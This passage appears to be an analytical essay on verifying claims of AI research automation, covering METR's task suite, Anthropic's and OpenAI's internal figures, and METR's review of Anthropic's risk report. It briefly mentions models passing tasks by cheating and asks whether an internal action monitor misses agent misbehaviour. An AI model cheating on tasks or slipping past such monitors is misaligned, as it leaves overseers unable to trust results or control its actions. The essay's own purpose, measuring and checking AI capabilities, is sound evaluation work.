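Task lengths and pass rates also don't show whether the tasks are sound. Marcus's critical 2025 essay, *The latest AI scaling graph*, objected to using human time as the scale but described METR's published examples as diverse, challenging and of high quality. One asks for code to match payments across time zones and currencies, with a 3,000-word specification. But these examples were a poor guide to the other tasks, as are any that a benchmark's owner selects. In January 2026, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others,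 together 32% of the suite. METR said the usual reasons for such changes were confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

Critics can also challenge the suite's realism without seeing the private tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* relies largely on METR's own list of differences between the tasks and real work. For example, a program must be able to score every task, and no task involves working with other agents. Witkin also calls the group of people who supplied the human times small and biased.

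METR's openness therefore lets outsiders check almost every step after a program marks an attempt as a pass or a fail. They can recompute a horizon, fit a different curve, drop suspect tasks and show that a forecast depends on a few of them. They can't tell whether the program marked the attempt correctly or whether the model had seen the task before. Sometimes they can identify the data they would need to settle a question. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

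### Models that outgrow the suite

The suite is running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) described version 1.1 as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February 2026, a month after releasing it. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. No task in version 1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, so if a model passes most of the long ones, there is little evidence of where its curve falls below one half. A 40-hour horizon measured on this suite would mostly reflect the shape of the fitted curve.

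METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of them useful.

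Designing an evaluation is much closer to a researcher's job than passing a fixed set of software tests, so the new tasks should support better claims about research ability. But their results are harder to check from published data because they depend on the judgment of METR's staff. If every score were zero, an outsider couldn't tell whether the designs were bad or the reviewers too demanding. Other researchers would have to read the designs and rate them independently. METR could allow this without revealing an answer key, since these tasks don't have one.

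## Outside checks of developers' claims about AI research automation

METR can give its tasks to any model that a developer lets it test, and outsiders can recompute most of the analysis that follows. Neither check is possible when a developer claims that AI is automating the company's internal research. Those tasks are real work, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing, and they depend on secret code and data. They also can't be repeated, because once someone has fixed the run, there is no problem left to test a second model on.

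The model may be secret too. Drawing on a workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that companies often use new models in their research before releasing them. The developer itself also defines success, collects the records and grades them.

Developers may have reasons either to overstate or to understate how much AI can automate their research, so an outsider can't correct for this by assuming that they always exaggerate. Investors like to hear that AI is speeding up a company's research, but the same company's safety report may depend on AI being unable to do that research alone.

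### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the word comes from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without any human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic puts more than 90% of its research work at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

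Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported the company's figure. At AL4 a person still sets the task, although "drives" suggests that Claude decides the direction of the research.

Anthropic worked out the 26% from internal records such as Slack messages, and it used its own models to rate them. The line between AL3 and AL4 is blurred, so the result could depend heavily on how a model draws it. Let $L$ be the true share of work at AL4, and suppose that 90% of all work is at AL3 or AL4. If the rater wrongly promotes a fraction $f$ of the AL3 work, the reported share is

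$$L + f\,(0.90 - L)$$

With $f$ at 10%, a true share of 19% comes out as 26%. With $f$ at 20%, a true share of 10% does.

If half of the work was at AL3 in February, a rater that wrongly promoted just 2% of it to AL4 would have reported 1% of all work at AL4, even with no true cases. Anthropic reported less than 1% for that month. So a generous rater can't explain the rise, provided that the same model rated both months by the same standard and the records were equally detailed. The argument is much weaker if AL3 work was still rare in February.

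The share of work Claude leads also depends on whether work is counted in tasks or hours. Suppose Claude leads 26 out of 100 tasks, and those 26 would each take a person two hours while the other 74 would each take ten. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks, but those tasks account for less than 7% of the hours. Estimating how much faster the research goes requires the share of hours.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three measurements, along with oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. The company's earlier *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent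 estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May, but another Claude judged whether each session had succeeded.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

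The definition doesn't specify a success rate, and whether a model meets it depends heavily on the rate required. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 has very roughly a 40% chance of completing a task that would take a person three working days. If that is good enough, a rival's model may have qualified half a year earlier. But Opus 4.6 can complete only tasks that would take a person 70 minutes if an intern has to succeed 80% of the time.

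OpenAI also published figures on how much its researchers use AI. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), agents now log 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, although in June they still worked less than the humans did. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents consumed more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure effort, so three days that an agent spends on a dead end still count towards the total.

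The number of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August, is closer to a measure of output. But available computing power grew over the same period, so OpenAI's researchers might have run more experiments even with last year's agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest. It sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, using a framework from Epoch AI, and found that agents still rarely did high-level planning.

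### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most thorough outside check of such a claim is METR's review of an earlier document, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued in the report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR published its conclusions about that argument in May.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, had reached the top of most of the company's tests for autonomous work, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule anything out. It relied instead on a survey of 16 staff members, from which it concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and hence could not fully automate AI research. Because Anthropic treats AI research as an early indicator for other fields, it considered the risk very low in those fields too.

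In the most important survey question, respondents judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (grade L4 at Anthropic) within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if every respondent had chosen that answer, their estimates could have ranged from zero to nearly 50%, so the result couldn't support a claim that the risk was "very low".

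Anthropic disclosed in the model's documentation that five of the 16 participants had initially chosen a different answer. After contacting the five, it reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

When METR asked for details, Anthropic said that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR still considered the published summary inaccurate, because it counted a missing answer as a no. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and one didn't say.

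METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to play down the model in a conversation than in a survey, though the summaries it saw gave it no reason to think this had happened. Contacting only those who gave alarming answers would also have removed errors in only one direction, even if the follow-ups were polite. Suppose two people misread the question, one who believed that the model met the threshold but ticked "unlikely", and one who believed that it didn't but ticked "likely". Anthropic would have contacted only the second person and corrected only that mistake.

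The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger protections, and its first sentence stated that the answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated both the wording and the small number of respondents as minor issues.

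METR took the problem of calibration more seriously, because its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge such effects from their own work. It was especially sceptical that staff who had not spent much time with a model could estimate what the model might do with better tools.

Two of METR's objections would apply even to a flawless survey. One is that Anthropic gave no explicit argument for treating AI research as the early indicator. METR thought it probably was one, but had not investigated the matter and lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons. The other is that AI can speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If AI does a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole goes faster by a factor of

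$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes more than five times as fast, assuming that the steps follow one another and the company has enough computing power. METR's own example is a company where AI carries out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans choose the direction. METR therefore marked itself as "uncertain" about whether the absence of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

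The same formula applies to Anthropic's September figure. If Claude led 26% of the hours and did that work instantly, but sped up nothing else, research would go only about 35% faster. The speedup could be much larger across the more than 90% of work in which Claude takes at least a large part, depending on how much time it saves there.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence. It relied on its own evaluations of the model, and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating an important field. Anthropic's private material, which included examples of the model's mistakes, also suggested lower risk, but METR didn't think it was enough by itself.

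### What the review could and couldn't test

A careful reader of the risk report could have questioned a survey of 16 people, but only someone with access to the survey could have found that its lowest answer was "under 50%" or that one answer was missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the missing answer and to add the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the software improvements and the report had left out. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that took the expected corrections into account, and advised people to read the first.

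As conditions of this access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. Anthropic did neither, and METR would have been free to say that redactions had occurred. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout the review that it was under way. That weakened the veto considerably, since people would have noticed if an announced review never appeared. The veto could still have influenced how METR phrased its criticism. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

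The published review is critical enough to show that Anthropic would tolerate embarrassment over its methods. It gives less evidence of what Anthropic would have done if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

METR did not check the survey from scratch, and it saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. It had run its evaluations of Opus 4.6 for purposes other than the review, and it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep so much of the evidence out of the public report. METR's tasks are also mostly private, so a reader who accepts the conclusion because of METR's tests is partly trusting METR's unpublished evidence instead of Anthropic's.

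METR's other evidence, months of public use, exists only for released models. The review covers Opus 4.6 and anything weaker, and it expressly excludes Claude Mythos Preview. METR officially began the review on March 6, and in the same month Anthropic was already asking its research staff how much Mythos Preview helped them. By the time METR published its verdict, Anthropic's researchers had a stronger model that the verdict didn't cover. A review that takes two months will often come too late to cover the developer's best model.

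Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, which covers events up to July 15 and again discusses automated AI research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but did not, and thinks it should next time.

### Showing that an ability exists or is missing

Anthropic argued in February that a model lacked an ability, while OpenAI's claim about its research intern is that a model has one. These claims need different evidence, because a single well-documented success can show that a model is able to do something, while a failure shows only that it didn't do it on that attempt.

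Suppose that a model fails all $n$ of its independent attempts at some kind of research task. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that can recognise a success would have a better than even chance of getting at least one in five attempts. The 14% also applies only to the prompts, tools and time limits used in the test. A developer who worked harder to get good results from the model might do much better, which is why METR cared whether Anthropic's staff could judge what improved tools would add.

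Leaked answers can make a model seem more capable than it is, but tests that reject correct work hide abilities it has. People who argue that AI can't yet do research should therefore worry more about such tests than about leaked answers.

Anthropic has published a demonstration that comes close to supporting a claim of presence. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, namely whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again. Anthropic measured success as

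$$\frac{\text{score achieved} - \text{score of the weak supervisor}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{score of the weak supervisor}}$$

so that 0% means no better than the weak model, and 100% means as good as training the strong model on correct answers. Two human researchers got to about 23% in roughly a week. The agents got to 97%, working 800 hours in total and using about $18,000 worth of computing.

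If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude gets more done per hour than the researchers did. It does show that agents can design and run a long series of experiments that ends in a good result. Anthropic points out that humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells. The demonstration is good evidence that Claude can pursue a measurable research goal, but little evidence that it can find a goal worth pursuing or notice that a high score won't hold up elsewhere.

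A test by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026 had the opposite outcome. Agents worked on unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. There were no published answers for a model to have been trained on, and the judges knew the questions from their own work. The agents had to satisfy these judges, whereas the agents in Anthropic's demonstration could keep raising a numerical score.

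By the formula above, two failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, so this is very weak evidence that agents can't do such research. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that they do it reliably, because an agent that succeeded 95% of the time would have only a 1 in 400 chance of failing both times. The original authors might also have judged the results harshly because they had already settled on their own way of answering the question. Other researchers in the field could rate the results without knowing whether a person or an agent had produced them.

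Outsiders can check a published demonstration only if they can inspect how it was produced. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of the research process, mostly in AI and machine learning. Of these, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Outsiders may therefore be able to run a system without being able to tell how it arrived at the result in the paper. The same share, 38%, reported any method of checking that a finding was new.

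Nine of the 24 systems work in a closed loop, acting on their own results without a human in between. Ding and colleagues found an external check within the loop in only one of the nine, which predates agents based on language models. They caution that their two coders agreed less often about autonomy and novelty than about which files were public, so the figures for public code and records are more reliable.

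A company that kept its seeds and records could show them to an outsider without publishing its code. OpenAI could support its claim about the research intern by picking ten tasks of several days each and letting outside researchers read the full record of every attempt, including the failed ones. Without the failures, the researchers couldn't tell an intern that usually succeeds from one that OpenAI had to run fifty times to get a success. Examples alone wouldn't support Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of the work, because even a hundred impressive ones wouldn't show what share of the work Claude leads.

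### Indicators that don't depend on a survey

Such a share can only come from systematic records. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that benchmarks can't fill the gap, since they mostly test software engineering, and say little about the choice of research ideas or about what happens when AI has to fit into a real organisation. They propose 14 measures, of which some concern how much AI does and others its effects on progress and on human oversight. The table gives five of them, with other reasons why each might change:

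| Measure | Who should track it or collect reports | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research spending that goes to capital rather than staff | Companies, and governments in confidence | More expensive chips, or one very large training run |
| How a company divides its computing power | Companies, governments in confidence, and outsiders using public sources | A surge in customers |
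| Number of researchers | Companies, and outsiders using public sources | A new project, or a shortage of money |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with time-tracking software made by outsiders | Careless record-keeping |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Companies, governments in confidence, and outsiders through surveys | Changing ideas of what counts as high-stakes |

Payroll and spending figures have an advantage over opinion surveys because accountants can check them and nobody has to guess how productive they would have been without AI. But they measure automation less directly. A company that spends more on chips and less on people may be replacing researchers with AI, or may just be training a bigger model. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and want people to read several together. For example, it would be worrying if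 companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions and also found more defects in AI-generated work, even though either change alone might be harmless.

They also ask whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether humans can still oversee the result. The second question is hard to answer from totals, as Anthropic's September figures show. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 of more than a billion. That rate could mean that the agents hardly ever misbehave, or that the monitor misses most of their misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues propose retrospective studies of how well oversight worked, which could show which explanation is right, but they rank these studies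 as the most laborious of the measures they recommend to companies.

Toner and colleagues similarly group the useful indicators into broad measures of AI capability, benchmarks specific to AI research, and signs from inside the companies. Signs from inside the companies are the scarcest. When the report came out in January 2026, the public depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release, and the first laws on transparency in AI development didn't focus on research automation. Participants in their workshop feared that AI research might accelerate enormously inside a company with few effects visible outside until late.

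They also doubted that better data would settle the argument. Those with strong views fell into two camps. One expected AI to take over most of the research and improve quickly, and the other expected progress to level off much earlier. The camps started from different assumptions about how research works, and each could explain the same numbers in its own way. If the share of work that Claude led rose from 26% to 60%, someone in the first camp would see the trend continuing. Someone in the second could reply that the remaining 40% contains the judgment that limits progress, so automating the rest achieves little.

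The sceptic's reply has some substance, but it also implies a prediction. If judgment is the bottleneck, the capabilities of new models should not improve much faster as the share rises, whereas they should if execution is the bottleneck. Both camps could write down beforehand how much faster they expect progress to be at a share of 60%, which would make the result harder to explain away. They would first have to agree that the 60% figure was accurate.

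They would need someone with access to the records for that. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. As of September 2026, the plan was for them to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like the automation index. There is some precedent for this. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, though not on research automation.

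Embedded evaluators could check the 26% fairly cheaply. They would draw 200 work records at random and rate them on Epoch AI's scale without seeing the ratings that Anthropic's models had given. If they found the same share, its standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 points, which is accurate enough to tell 26% from 10%. They would have to draw the sample themselves, from a complete list, and two people should rate each record to see how often they agree on where AL3 ends. They could also ask employees the question from the February survey again, with percentages for answers, about the model those employees are using that week.
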